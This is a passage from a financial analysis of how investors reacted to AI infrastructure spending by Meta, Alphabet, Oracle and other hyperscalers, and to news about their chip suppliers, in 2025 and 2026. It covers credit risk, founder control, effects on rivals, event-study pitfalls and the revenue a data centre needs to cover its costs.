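The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk. But lenders still doubted that CoreWeave would have the time its data centres needed. Its managers said they would not borrow at those rates, which could avoid some of the cost but leaves them dependent on customers and partners.

Lenders had singled out Oracle much earlier. According to The Edge Singapore, the Bank of England drew attention in December 2025 to the cost of insuring Oracle's debt and noted that the company kept less of its revenue as free cash flow than some larger hyperscalers. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found the same division across the market. Its *Rising financing costs bite into markets* (2026) reported that higher financing costs had hit lower-rated and some AI-linked borrowers hardest.

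In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the hyperscalers, too, were becoming more exposed. It expected them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It estimated their total debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX.

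Ordinary debt is the smaller part of that $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reported that the US Federal Reserve counted a little over $800 billion of debt on the balance sheets of seven technology companies. The $4 trillion may cover a different group of companies, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. The rest consists of leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and similar promises, as EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explained. A company that rents its data centres can therefore have modest debt and still owe a great deal if demand is lower than expected.

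The Bank of England also said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI investment might be adding to the upward pressure on interest rates around the world. Higher rates make distant cash worth less today, so shareholders everywhere could lose patience with a company's plans even if neither the plans nor the company's credit had changed.

None of this explains Alphabet's fall in October. The slowdown in search seems a better explanation than fear about its debts, because the Bank of England found wider gaps between corporate and government bond yields mainly among lower-rated AI borrowers, and Alphabet is not one of them. A sharp drop in Alphabet's bonds on the same day would have made debt the better explanation.

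### Control

Shareholders who dislike Meta's spending can sell their shares but can't outvote Zuckerberg. He said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that spending too little was the greater risk, according to Cingari.

Shares could fall further on bad news when a founder controls the company. Suppose investors in a company worth $1.6 trillion come to believe it will waste $40 billion a year. The shares should fall by 2.5% if investors think other shareholders could stop the waste after one year, but by up to 12.5% if they think a controlling founder could continue it for five.

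However, Zuckerberg had the same control over Meta when its shares fell 7% in October as when they rose 10.4% in January 2026, so his control can't by itself explain why the reaction changed. It may have made the October fall worse, but only once investors had another reason to doubt the spending.

Alphabet and Microsoft are also hard to reconcile with the idea that investors give founder-controlled companies less time. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes, and Page has reportedly said he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. Investors still accepted the company's enormous budget in February 2026. A week earlier, Microsoft's shares had fallen 10%, although it has no controlling shareholder.

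SpaceX fits the explanation better. Elon Musk controls the company, and Axios reported that its shares fell to new lows after its revenue exceeded analysts' expectations. Musk had told investors that yearly revenue could reach $1 trillion by 2030, but his long account of the rockets, data centres and power this would require unnerved them. SpaceX also had negative free cash flow, so Musk's control may have contributed little to the fall in its shares.

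### Size

The largest companies usually also have the most cash and the best credit, so patience that investors show because of a company's finances can easily be mistaken for an effect of its size. A given budget also matters less to a larger company, but measuring the unexpected spending as a share of market value removes that advantage. Older research gives no reason to expect size to bring any other advantage, since Shenoy and Vafeas found that larger companies gained less from announcing capital spending.

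Seven companies are too few for a regression to establish why investors give some more time than others. A model with cash flow, orders, debt and control would have to estimate five numbers, including the constant, from seven observations, so it would fit almost any pattern. Adding company size would require a sixth estimate.

Comparing one company with itself over a few months is more informative, because its size and voting structure hardly change in that time. Alphabet was about as large and creditworthy in October 2026 as in February. Its free cash flow was much weaker, but its search growth had also slowed, and analysts blamed search for most of the fall in its share price. Oracle's orders grew throughout the year, but its shares did worst when it asked for more outside money and better when customers offered to supply some of it.

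Smaller companies with sound finances would provide another test of whether investors give companies more time because of their finances or their size. F5 and Dynatrace could both afford share buybacks, but their shares still fell sharply when higher costs reduced their profit forecasts. Neither was building data centres, so a stronger test would be a mid-sized company with plenty of cash and little debt that announced a large AI infrastructure budget. If its shares held up as well as Alphabet's did in February 2026, that would suggest finances matter more than size.

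## How does one company's budget affect the shares of suppliers and rivals?

When a hyperscaler raises its budget, suppliers can expect more orders and rivals may have to spend more to keep up, so the news can move their shares too. In July 2026, chipmakers' shares barely fell on a day when the biggest spenders' shares dropped sharply. On two days in October, chipmakers' shares fell about as much as the spenders' or more. Investors may have begun to doubt that the orders would last, although interest rates, the war with Iran and a weak forecast from Intel also affected prices.

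### How much a supplier should gain

Much of a hyperscaler's capex becomes revenue for other listed companies. Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD sell processors, Micron sells memory, Marvell sells networking chips, Dell and Super Micro sell complete servers, and GE Vernova sells power equipment. But suppliers' shareholders gain only the profit on these orders, because the rest pays for wages, materials and factories.

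In this invented example, a company worth $2 trillion unexpectedly adds $20 billion to its budget and wastes all of it.

| Company | Extra orders | Profit kept | Change in value | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spender worth $2tn | – | – | −$20bn | −1.0% |
| Chipmaker worth $4tn | $10bn | 50% | +$5bn | +0.1% |
| Server maker worth $50bn | $4bn | 5% | +$0.2bn | +0.4% |

These effects are as small as the ones the NPV rule predicts for spenders. A 3% rise in the chipmaker's shares would add $120 billion to its market value, 24 times its profit on the new orders. A rise that large would make sense only if investors expected many more orders in later years, from this customer or others.

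News from one supplier can also move the shares of others. On 22 July 2026, Super Micro's shares rose nearly 20% and Dell's rose 9.3%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as market awaits key earnings* (2026). GE Vernova's shares fell 8.7% the same day on its own disappointing results. An index of many suppliers is therefore a better guide to expected AI spending than any one supplier's shares.

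### How rivals' shares react

A company's investment can hurt its rivals by taking their customers, which economists call the competitive effect. The announcement can also reveal something about the whole industry, such as strong demand, and move rivals' shares in the same direction as the announcer's, which economists call the contagion effect.

In *Intra-Industry Effects of Corporate Capital Investment Announcements*, Chen, Ho and Shih compared the two effects in 250 US announcements from 1989 to 1998. They combined each announcer's rivals into a single portfolio so that each announcement counted only once. Over two days, the announcers' shares gained an average of 0.46% and the rivals' lost 0.28%. Both results were statistically significant and suggest that the competitive effect was usually stronger.

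Some rivals lost more than others:

| Comparison | Rivals' average return | Rivals' average return |
|---|---|---|
| Announcer's own return | High: −0.47% | Low: −0.09% |
| Announcer's timing | First in its industry: −0.48% | Later: −0.08% |
| Rivals' debt | High: −0.37% | Low: −0.20% |
| Rivals' investment opportunities | Poor: −0.39% | Good: −0.18% |

Rivals with heavy debts may be unable to raise the money to respond, which could matter for Oracle and CoreWeave when a richer company expands. But all the factors Chen and colleagues tested explained only about 9% of the differences in rivals' returns. Rivals had statistically significant losses in only eight of the 66 industries. Rivals of chipmakers lost 0.30% and rivals of software companies lost 0.27%, but chance could explain either loss.

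The study estimated that an announcer gained $49 million on average, at 1989 prices, while an average-sized rival lost $16 million. It concluded that about a third of the gain came from rivals, but that share counts only one rival's loss. If an announcer had four such rivals, they would lose $64 million in total, more than the announcer gained. Shareholders in the industry as a whole could then be worse off, perhaps because the extra capacity lowers prices for customers.

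Hyperscalers usually announce their budgets alongside other news, but Chen and colleagues excluded such announcements. They also noted that most earlier research on earnings, mergers, dividends and bankruptcies had found contagion, meaning that rivals' shares moved in the same direction as the announcing company's. A hyperscaler's report could therefore hurt rivals' shares through its budget and help them through its sales figures on the same evening.

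### What each pattern suggests

Comparing spenders with suppliers can help show why investors sold or bought. The table refers to share prices relative to the wider market.

| Spenders | Suppliers | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Up | Money is moving from spenders' shareholders to suppliers' | Weakness in a spender's main business; good news from a supplier |
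| Down | Down | Investors doubt AI demand and expect spending to fall later | Higher interest rates; tighter lending; funds selling all technology shares |
| Up | Up | AI demand is stronger than investors thought | Lower interest rates; a general recovery in technology shares |
| Up | Down | Spenders will need to buy less equipment | Good results from a spender and bad results from a supplier on the same day |

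On 1 July 2026, Meta's shares rose 8.8% on plans to sell spare AI computing capacity, while chipmakers' shares fell, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends choppy session lower as tech shares drop* (2026). A company with spare capacity may buy fewer chips, and its customers may not need to buy their own. But 1 July was also the first trading day after the market's best quarter since 2020, so some investors may have been taking profits on chip shares.

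Spenders and suppliers can also fall together without any budget news. On 16 July, Alphabet's shares lost almost 4.5% after reports that it had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026). Meta, Amazon and Nvidia fell too. Contagion fits these falls better than competition does, since a delay at Google might mean that AI progress was slowing for everyone. Meta and Amazon should have risen if investors had mainly expected rivals to win Google's customers.

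### Three large falls compared

Figures marked † and uncited details about January 2025 and November 2026 come from general knowledge of the public record. Readers should check them against price data before using them. The chip index is the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large US-listed chip companies.

| Closing move | 27 January 2025 | 23 July 2026 | 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
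| Alphabet | −4.2%† | −7.1% | −1.4% |
| Amazon | +0.2%† | −4.6% | −1.4% |
| Meta | +1.9%† | −3.4% | −1.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1%† | −2.2% | −1.6% |
| Nvidia | −17.0%† | Down more than 1% | −4.2% |
| Chip index | −9.2%† | −0.5% | ? |
| S&P 500 | −1.5%† | −1.2% | −1.8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.1%† | −2.2% | −2.9% |

The July figures, except Nvidia's, come from 闫 (2026), in *US stocks plunge as Alphabet, Tesla shares tumble, oil prices rise*, and 龙, in *关税战”来最惨的1天！美股“科技龙头”Mag 7单日市值蒸发近8000亿美元*. 陆 reported Nvidia's. The 30 October figures come from Kiplinger.

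On 27 January 2025, investors sold chip shares because DeepSeek's cheaply trained model suggested that AI companies might need fewer chips. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value†, more than the four hyperscalers' combined capex for that year. Power companies that hoped to supply data centres also fell sharply. Meta rose and Amazon hardly moved, which fits the idea that spenders could get the same results for less money. Alphabet's larger fall may reflect competition, since DeepSeek's model was a cheap alternative to Google's.

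DeepSeek had released the model a week earlier, but its app reached the top of Apple's US download chart only over the weekend before the fall, so it is unclear when investors learned the news. President Trump had also threatened Colombia with tariffs that weekend, the Federal Reserve was about to meet, and Meta had announced its $60–65 billion budget on the Friday. But this other news would not explain why chip and power companies fell so much further than the rest of the market.

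Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon had announced large budget increases, so any investors who had expected lower budgets were wrong. Cheaper AI can raise total spending on chips if usage grows enough.

On 23 July 2026, Apple, Nvidia, Tesla and the four hyperscalers lost a combined $787 billion in market value, according to *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears* (Revell, 2026). (龙 gives $797 billion.) Alphabet, which had raised its budget the evening before, accounted for roughly $300 billion of the total. Tesla's shares fell 14.5% after its profit missed forecasts and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised heavy capital spending.

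The chip index lost only 0.5%, less than the S&P 500. Jonathan Krinsky, an analyst at the brokerage BTIG, found this split unusual. The chip index had never risen on earlier days when the seven companies fell by 3% or more. It didn't rise this time either, but it fell much less than the companies' losses would suggest. Of the three cases, this one most resembles money moving from spenders to suppliers.

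Amazon, Meta and Microsoft fell that day even though they had announced nothing. Investors may have expected them to match Alphabet's spending. Apple, which has largely stayed out of the spending race, fell the least of the seven. Amazon raised its budget the following week, while Microsoft kept its capital spending steady. These facts are consistent with a spending race, but they don't rule out a simpler explanation.

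The competing news was bad for most companies. Oil rose above $100 a barrel as the war with Iran continued, and 闫 reported that the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 4.7%. Traders put the chance of an interest rate rise by September at 82%, up from 52% a week before. Higher rates should also have hurt chip shares, whose prices depend on profits many years away, so rates alone can't explain why spenders fell so much further than suppliers.

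This time, on **30 October 2026**, suppliers' shares fell further than spenders' shares. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The four hyperscalers' shares all fell, but by slightly less than the S&P 500, so spenders were slightly up relative to the market, while suppliers were down. The large chip companies' losses lowered the S&P 500, which makes the hyperscalers look better by comparison.

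The main news was Intel's weak forecast, and no hyperscaler had raised its budget the evening before. The forecast sent Intel's shares down 28.6%. AMD, which also makes processors for personal computers, lost 10.9%. The chip index was down more than 7% late that morning, according to EconoTimes' *Intel Leads Semiconductor Selloff as Philadelphia Index Falls More Than 7%* (2026). Qualcomm and Arm, whose technology runs most smartphones, were down about 11%, while Broadcom and Micron were down about 5%.

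This ordering suggests that investors were worried about ordinary computers and phones at least as much as about AI. Intel's problem came partly from strong AI demand. As Kitson explained, data centres had used up so much memory that computers became more expensive. That should have been good news for memory makers, yet Micron fell, and SanDisk, which makes data storage chips, was down 11%. Christopher Low of FHN Financial thought investors were treating problems at particular companies as signs of an industry-wide slowdown, a reaction known as contagion.

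Hackers had also stolen more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and US elections were four days away. Interest rates probably didn't cause that day's fall, because bond yields dropped.

### What changed between July and October

The clearest comparison is between 23 July and 22 October, the day after Meta raised the bottom of its budget range. On each day, the company that had raised its budget lost about 7% and the S&P 500 lost 1.2%. But the chip index lost 0.5% in July and 6.7% in October, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026). Bond yields rose on the July day and fell on the October day, so from interest rates alone we would expect a larger fall in the chip index in July.

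A customer's plan to spend more this year should not reduce the value of its suppliers. Investors must have been thinking about later years, or about something unrelated to Meta. They may have stopped expecting AI to earn enough for the orders to continue, or they may have expected hyperscalers to run short of affordable funding. Associated Press' *The sell-off for tech stocks deepens* (2026) reported concern that high interest rates could slow data centre construction, even though yields had eased by the end of October.

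Chip shares may also have had further to fall, since the chip index was still up more than 70% for the year after the July fall. Suppliers' shares did not always fall so sharply when a spender disappointed investors. When Alphabet lost 12.6% on 29 October, the chip index lost only 1.4%, according to 신 (2026), in *미국 AI칩 투매…필라델피아 반도체 지수 1.42% 하락*. That fits the view that Alphabet's main problem was search, which matters less to chipmakers. Marvell fell 13% that day, but Morningstar reported that the company was in talks to buy Lumentum, an optical parts maker, and shares often fall when a company plans a large purchase.

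### Why savers lose money too

Many people own these companies through pension accounts without choosing them. An index fund that tracks the S&P 500 holds each company in proportion to its market value, so the largest spenders and suppliers affect it most. On the afternoon of 30 October, Nvidia's 5.3% fall was pulling the index down more than Intel's 30.9% fall, according to Associated Press, so Nvidia's weight in the index was at least about six times Intel's.

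A fund can lose money on a day when most shares rise. The Associated Press reported that the S&P 500 would have gained on 29 October without Alphabet. If Alphabet made up 6% of the index, its 12.6% fall lowered the index by about 0.76%, and the other companies raised it by about 0.46%.

A saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund lost about $300 that day and another $1,800 on 30 October. The same amount in a Nasdaq 100 fund would have lost about $3,500 on 30 October, based on the return in 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks fell sharply as Technology led losses* (2026). For most savers these were modest losses after a long rise, since the S&P 500 was only 3.4% below its record that afternoon.

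Index funds give savers some protection when money moves from spenders to suppliers, because the savers own both. If Meta wastes $1 on chips and Nvidia keeps 50 cents of it as profit, a saver who owns the same fraction of both companies bears only half of the loss. Index funds give no such protection when both companies' shares fall. Savers who also owned bonds made a small gain on them on 30 October, but in July bond prices fell along with shares.

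Index funds don't have to sell a share just because its price has fallen, since its weight in the index falls too. Funds that follow market trends do sell after a fall, and in July Charlie McElligott of the bank Nomura warned that they were already reducing their holdings, according to 龙. Such selling can lower the share prices of suppliers and rivals even when investors have no new reason to doubt those companies.

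### November 2026

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%†, although all four hyperscalers had already reported. Investors were worried about how companies would fund their AI spending, what returns it would bring, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction.

A fall that large can hide how investors reacted to any one announcement. Suppose a supplier raises its sales forecast one evening, and its shares fall 8% the next day while the Nasdaq falls 5.5%. If the shares normally move 1.2% for each 1% move in the Nasdaq, the expected fall is 6.6% and the abnormal return is −1.4%. If they normally move 1.8%, the expected fall is 9.9% and the abnormal return is +1.9%. Researchers can easily misjudge a volatile share's sensitivity by that much, and in this example the error would change whether the forecast looked like good or bad news.

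Longer event windows make this worse. A three-day window starting with Dynatrace's lower profit forecast on 3 November would include 5 November. If Dynatrace's shares normally move 1.2% for each 1% move in the Nasdaq, the market's fall would add about 6.6 percentage points to the raw loss.

Larger daily swings also make it harder to tell a real reaction from chance. CoreWeave's 5% rise on the evening of 10 November may have been a response to its funding plans, but a move of that size was not unusual for a share that had lost more than 40% in a month.

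## Do the reactions show what investors expect AI to earn?

One day's share price reaction is weak evidence of what investors expect AI to earn, because worries about funding, timing, risk or a company's managers can produce the same fall. The usual inference is that a company raised its AI budget and its shares fell, so investors must have decided that AI won't pay. It depends on four premises:

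1. Investors did not expect the budget.
2. No other news moved the share price.
3. The price moved because investors changed their view of what AI will earn.
4. The price reflects investors' average view.

Meta's 7% fall on 22 October 2026 is a good test because journalists recorded the share price at several points as the news came out.

### Was Meta's budget a surprise?

On 21 October, Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range by $5 billion and left the top unchanged. Analysts already expected it to spend about $140 billion, the new midpoint. Their average forecast had risen by more than $14 billion since April, according to a note Gerut cited. Investors had therefore learned about most of the extra spending over six months, and one day's share price can't show what they thought of it.

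The shares also moved the wrong way at first:

| New York time | Shares compared with the 21 October close | News by then |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October, evening | Up more than 5%, and 7% at most | Results and new budget range |
| 22 October, 8:56am | Down 3% | Call with analysts |
| 22 October, 10:46am | Down 5.7% | Filing that listed $825bn of commitments |
| 22 October, close | Down 7% | – |

The evening figures come from Gerut and from The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). The morning figures come from Moadel and from FinancialContent's *Why Meta (META) shares are getting obliterated today* (2026). If the new range had alarmed investors, the shares should have dropped as soon as Meta published it. Evening prices are unreliable, but the timing still suggests that the call or the filing caused the drop, rather than the range.

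The premise holds better for Alphabet and Amazon in February 2026, when each announced a budget more than $50 billion above forecasts. Alphabet's budget exceeded forecasts by more than Amazon's did, yet Alphabet's shares did slightly better than the market after the announcement.

### What else moved the price?

Meta's legal costs could explain the share price reaction, but investors already knew about the largest ones. News of the $25 billion order in New Mexico broke hours before the results, according to Gerut, so the closing price on 21 October probably reflected it. A charge of about $9.9 billion for a settlement over young users' safety cut the quarter's earnings from $7.40 a share to $3.83, but Meta had agreed to that settlement in August. The Straits Times reported that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, warned of further legal and regulatory risks, which may have been newer information.

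News about control of the company came out at the same time. Ingham reported that Meta had agreed to give Zuckerberg non-voting shares, which he could sell to pay a possible California wealth tax without losing votes. Shareholders who already disliked how much power he had could have sold because of this news.

Some of that day's fall in chip shares had nothing to do with Meta. Lam Research, which makes equipment for chip factories, fell 11.8% after it warned that supply problems would delay shipments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026).

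The easiest influence to remove is the S&P 500's 1.2% fall, which leaves an abnormal return of about −5.8%, or a loss of about $103 billion. Subtracting the whole fall may remove too much, because most US stocks rose that day, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026), so the index fell because of technology shares, including Meta's own.

### Could the bigger budget explain the loss?

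Meta's loss of more than $124 billion is consistent with Ingham's report that the company was worth almost $1.65 trillion after the fall. Meta must have been worth about $1.77 trillion before it, and 7% of that is about $124 billion.

The new range could have added at most $5 billion to an investor's forecast for 2026, and only if that investor had expected Meta to spend $130 billion, the bottom of the old range. Someone who expected $140 billion had no reason to change their forecast. Even if Meta wasted the whole $5 billion:

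*largest fall the new range could explain = $5bn ÷ $1,770bn = 0.3%*

The abnormal fall was about 20 times as large, so investors must have revised something bigger than this year's budget.

Meta's long-term commitments are one possibility. 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026) puts them at about $825 billion. That includes $355.7 billion of leases that have yet to start and $454.5 billion of purchases that Meta generally can't cancel, such as rented computing, electricity, headsets and smart glasses. The rest is up to $14.7 billion of cloud services. Payments due in 2027 under the purchase contracts rose from $81.7 billion to $121.4 billion in three months.

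The total had grown by about $125 billion since July, close to the $103 billion in market value that Meta lost. But Meta will pay the money over many years, which lowers its present value. If $40 billion of the increase falls due in 2027 and the rest in equal amounts from 2028 to 2036, the increase has a present value of about $86 billion at a discount rate of 10%. Investors would therefore have had to revise something else as well to produce the loss, even if they had expected none of the increase and thought Meta would get nothing for the money.

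Investors may have revised the value of what Meta had already bought. Its capital spending was about $70 billion in 2025 and should be about $140 billion in 2026. If investors had valued those assets at their combined cost of $210 billion and then halved that estimate, Meta's market value would have fallen by $105 billion without any change to its budget.

### Different worries can produce the same fall

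Suppose future AI profits made up 30% of Meta's value before the fall, or about $530 billion, and were expected to grow by 6% a year. With a starting discount rate of 10%, any one of the changes below would remove about $100 billion.

| What investors come to believe | Size of change needed |
|---|---|
| AI will earn less | Profits 19% lower for ever |
| AI will earn the same, but later | A delay of about 2.2 years |
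| AI profits are riskier | Discount rate on them up from 10% to 10.9% |
| Managers will waste money | $32bn wasted each year for four years |

Only the first of these is clearly a judgment about how much AI will earn. An investor who expects a two-year delay may still think AI will be just as profitable. Someone who distrusts Zuckerberg may sell Meta's shares and buy Microsoft's because they think AI will do well.

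Other evidence could help separate these explanations. Analysts' forecasts for later years show whether expected profits have changed, and option prices help show whether investors' view of risk has changed. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, and it costs more when investors expect larger swings in the share price or will pay more for protection against them.

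| Explanation | Analysts' long-term forecasts | Option prices | Suppliers' shares | Investor surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower AI profits | Fall and stay lower | May not change | Fall | AI will earn less |
| Later AI profits | Fall for a few years, then recover | May not change | Hold steady unless customers delay orders | AI will take longer |
| Higher discount rate | Do not change | Rise | Fall | Same profits, more risk |
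| Distrust of managers | Fall for one company | Rise for one company, if at all | Hold steady or rise | Managers are overspending |

No single measure is enough to show what investors expect AI to earn. Analysts often revise their forecasts late, and suppliers' shares fall both when investors expect lower AI profits and when they demand a higher return. Surveys ask investors directly, but people may make a hurried sale sound more reasoned than it was.

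Suppliers' shares fell along with Meta's on 22 October, which suggests that distrust of Meta's managers was not the only cause of the decline. CoreWeave fell more than 10% and GE Vernova fell 10.6%, according to Xinhua.

Government bond yields don't explain the fall in share prices, because yields fell too, and lower yields tend to raise share prices. The yield on ten-year US bonds dropped by more than 0.17 percentage points to 4.96%, its largest one-day fall of the year. If the discount rate on a share falls from 10% to 9.83% and the company's cash flow grows by 6% a year, the share should gain about 4%. Interest rates are a better explanation for the previous week's fall. On 14 October a report showed faster inflation and the Nasdaq fell 1.9%, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026).

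Investors could still have demanded a higher return for the particular risks of AI. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) found some evidence that they do. Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks into four kinds of news and estimated how strongly each company's shares responded to each kind. For one kind, the most responsive shares beat the least responsive by about 0.5% a month after standard adjustments for risk. Shen labels this kind "misinformation", but coverage of it mostly peaked when there was news about AI laws and safety commitments.

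Shen thinks that such news makes policy clearer, and that investors want extra return for holding shares that do badly when policy is unclear. Companies that invested heavily were more exposed. On this view, a setback in AI policy could lower a heavy spender's share price even if nobody changed their profit forecasts. But the other three kinds of news had no reliable effect, and Shen inferred the link to policy from the articles behind the peaks.

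Lenders did become more worried about Meta that day. The yearly cost of insuring its debt for five years rose to a record 1.193% of the amount insured, according to 信報財經新聞's *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%*, and its bonds lost value relative to US government bonds. The cost of insuring Oracle's, Microsoft's and Broadcom's debt rose too. Meta's yearly chance of default was at most about 2%, by the same calculation that gave about 17% for CoreWeave.

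Higher borrowing costs would reduce Meta's value by far less than $100 billion. If Meta eventually had to pay one percentage point more on $200 billion of debt, it would pay an extra $2 billion a year. If that continued forever, it would reduce Meta's value today by $20 billion. Meta's long-term debt at the end of September was only about $81 billion.

The cost of selling shares is also too small to explain the fall. Four days after it, Meta announced a $95 billion offering, its first issue of new stock since 2013, including about $60 billion of the new non-voting shares (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). If Meta sold all the shares at 5% below their true value, existing shareholders would lose about $5 billion. Meta's need for so much money probably mattered more, because it suggested that the company would spend more in later years than investors had assumed, or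 that its business would bring in less cash to pay for it.

### Does the price reflect investors' average view?

A share price is closer to an average of possible outcomes than to a forecast of the most likely one. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of earning a company $1 trillion in today's money and a 90% chance of earning it nothing. The average is $100 billion, so investors might pay close to that for the company's AI business even though they all think it will probably fail. If the chance of success falls to 9%, the business loses $10 billion of value, even though the most likely outcome is still that it earns nothing.

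The average also gives more weight to investors with more money. Pessimists who own no shares and can't easily sell short have little influence on the price, and index funds' trades don't reflect any view about AI.

Even if the price were a perfect average, working out the profits behind it would require knowing the discount rate. Suppose a company's AI business will bring in $20 billion next year and investors value it at $500 billion. The growth formula then gives:

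*discount rate − growth rate = $20bn ÷ $500bn = 4%*

A stock has the same price whether investors expect 6% growth and want a 10% return or expect 5% growth and want 9%. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, call this the joint-test problem, following the economist Eugene Fama. If a price looks too high or too low, either investors have made a mistake or the analyst has assumed the wrong discount rate or left out a source of growth.

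### Reactions to new AI models

Share price reactions to new AI models show how investors value progress in AI more clearly than reactions to budget announcements do. Most of the companies whose shares respond to a model's release have announced nothing themselves, so the reactions aren't mixed with responses to news about their own budgets or earnings.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied these releases with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' paid requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. For each week from January 2024 to April 2026, they combined the growth in text processed, money spent and active users into one index. They estimated how closely each company's shares moved with the index, sorted the companies into five groups by that estimate, and compared the most responsive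 group with the least responsive.

Over the five days around a release by a leading developer, the most responsive group beat the least responsive by 1.7%. Adjusting for market risk and for characteristics such as size, profitability and recent performance reduced the gap to 0.9%. The unadjusted gap was significant at the 1% level, but the adjusted gap was significant only at the looser 10% level. Releases by less advanced developers had weaker effects.

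Part of the gap would probably have appeared without a release. In weeks with no leading release, the most responsive group still outperformed by an average of 0.34%, so about 1.4 of the 1.7 percentage points were unusual. The adjusted gap shrinks more, because it averaged about 0.53% a week over the whole period, leaving less than 0.4 percentage points that a release might have added.

The study therefore gives moderately good evidence that investors expect better AI to help some companies more than others. A follow-up, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), found that companies whose shares were one standard deviation more responsive to AI use later increased capital spending about 9% faster. This suggests that the share price movements contain information about companies' plans.

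These reactions don't show that data centres will be profitable. The 1.7% gap between the two groups of companies could mean that investors expect AI to create new profits for the first group or to take profits from the second. If the groups were equal in size, and the first gained 0.85% while the second lost 0.85%, AI might have moved value between them without adding any.

The winners may also be AI's customers. Retail had the most positive links with AI use of any industry, although some classifications count Amazon as a retailer. If competition between developers makes AI cheaper, an online shop may gain while the data centre's owner loses. A better model can also run on fewer chips or make older chips less useful, so progress in AI can hurt a company that has just bought $20 billion of hardware. Faster capital spending after a share price rise doesn't mean the spending was worthwhile,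 since heavy spenders have tended to lag in the long run.

### What a data centre has to earn

To judge whether AI spending pays, investors need to compare revenue with the full yearly cost of the equipment. Wang and Chen give a simple condition:

*yearly AI revenue ≥ (capex ÷ useful life) + running costs + (cost of capital × money invested)*

The first term is depreciation. Running costs include power, cooling, staff and maintenance. The last term is the yearly return that shareholders and lenders require. Companies deduct only part of this return when they calculate reported profit.

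The $10 billion data centre from earlier has $6 billion of servers and $4 billion of buildings and other equipment that last 20 years. Suppose it costs $1.1 billion a year to run, investors want a 10% return, and it would bring in $5 billion a year if customers rented all of its capacity at today's prices. The table gives the first year's figures.

| | Servers last five years | Servers last three years |
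|---|---|---|
| Cost of equipment used up | $1.4bn | $2.2bn |
| Running costs | $1.1bn | $1.1bn |
| Return on $10bn at 10% | $1.0bn | $1.0bn |
| Revenue needed | $3.5bn | $4.3bn |
| Capacity it must rent out at today's prices | 70% | 86% |
| Capacity it must rent out if prices fall by 20% | 88% | 108% |

If servers last three years and rental prices are lower, the data centre can't cover its costs even when customers rent all of it. The revenue needed falls a little each year as the company recovers its investment, but rental prices for ageing chips usually fall too. So demand for AI could fill most data centres while their owners still earned less than investors wanted.

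On the same assumptions, with servers lasting five years, Meta's $140 billion budget for 2026 would need about $49 billion a year in extra revenue or cost savings. Meta reported third-quarter revenue $13.4 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $53 billion at a yearly rate. AI may not have caused all of that growth, because Meta's advertising was growing before it spent this much on AI. The growth also has to pay for equipment bought in earlier years. If AI caused a third of the growth, it brought in only about $18 billion a year. The comparison is also a little early, because some of the equipment bought in 2026 won't be in use yet.

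### How much weight the reactions deserve

The strongest argument that the reactions show what investors expect AI to earn starts with the scale of the plans. If investors expected about 12 cents less value from each dollar of Meta's $825 billion of commitments, Meta's market value would fall by around $100 billion, ignoring the delay before the returns arrive. A modest change in expected returns could therefore explain a fall that looks far too large next to a $5 billion change in this year's spending range.

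Other share prices that day support this reading. AI suppliers and CoreWeave fell sharply, while makers of everyday consumer goods gained 3.1% and most US stocks rose, so investors were selling AI stocks in particular. Meta's shares had also risen in January, when it forecast much more revenue alongside a much larger budget. Investors reacting only to the size of the budget would have sold then too.

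Investors may sell AI shares because they are worried about funding or risk, not because they expect AI to earn less. Meta's share price also changed too quickly to reflect a steady judgement of AI's long-term profits. Meta's market value fell by about $250 billion between its highest point on the evening of 21 October and the next day's close. FinancialContent counted 16 moves of more than 5% in Meta's shares over the previous year, which is more than one a month.

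A budget also contains little of the information needed to judge whether the payback condition will be met. Investors could not tell from Meta's new range how long its servers would last, how much of their capacity it would use or how much revenue they would bring in. For single announcements, the case against treating reactions as a measure of what investors expect AI to earn is therefore stronger than the case for it. Reactions are better evidence when the news is directly about those numbers, as when Oracle reported higher rental prices for its older chips.
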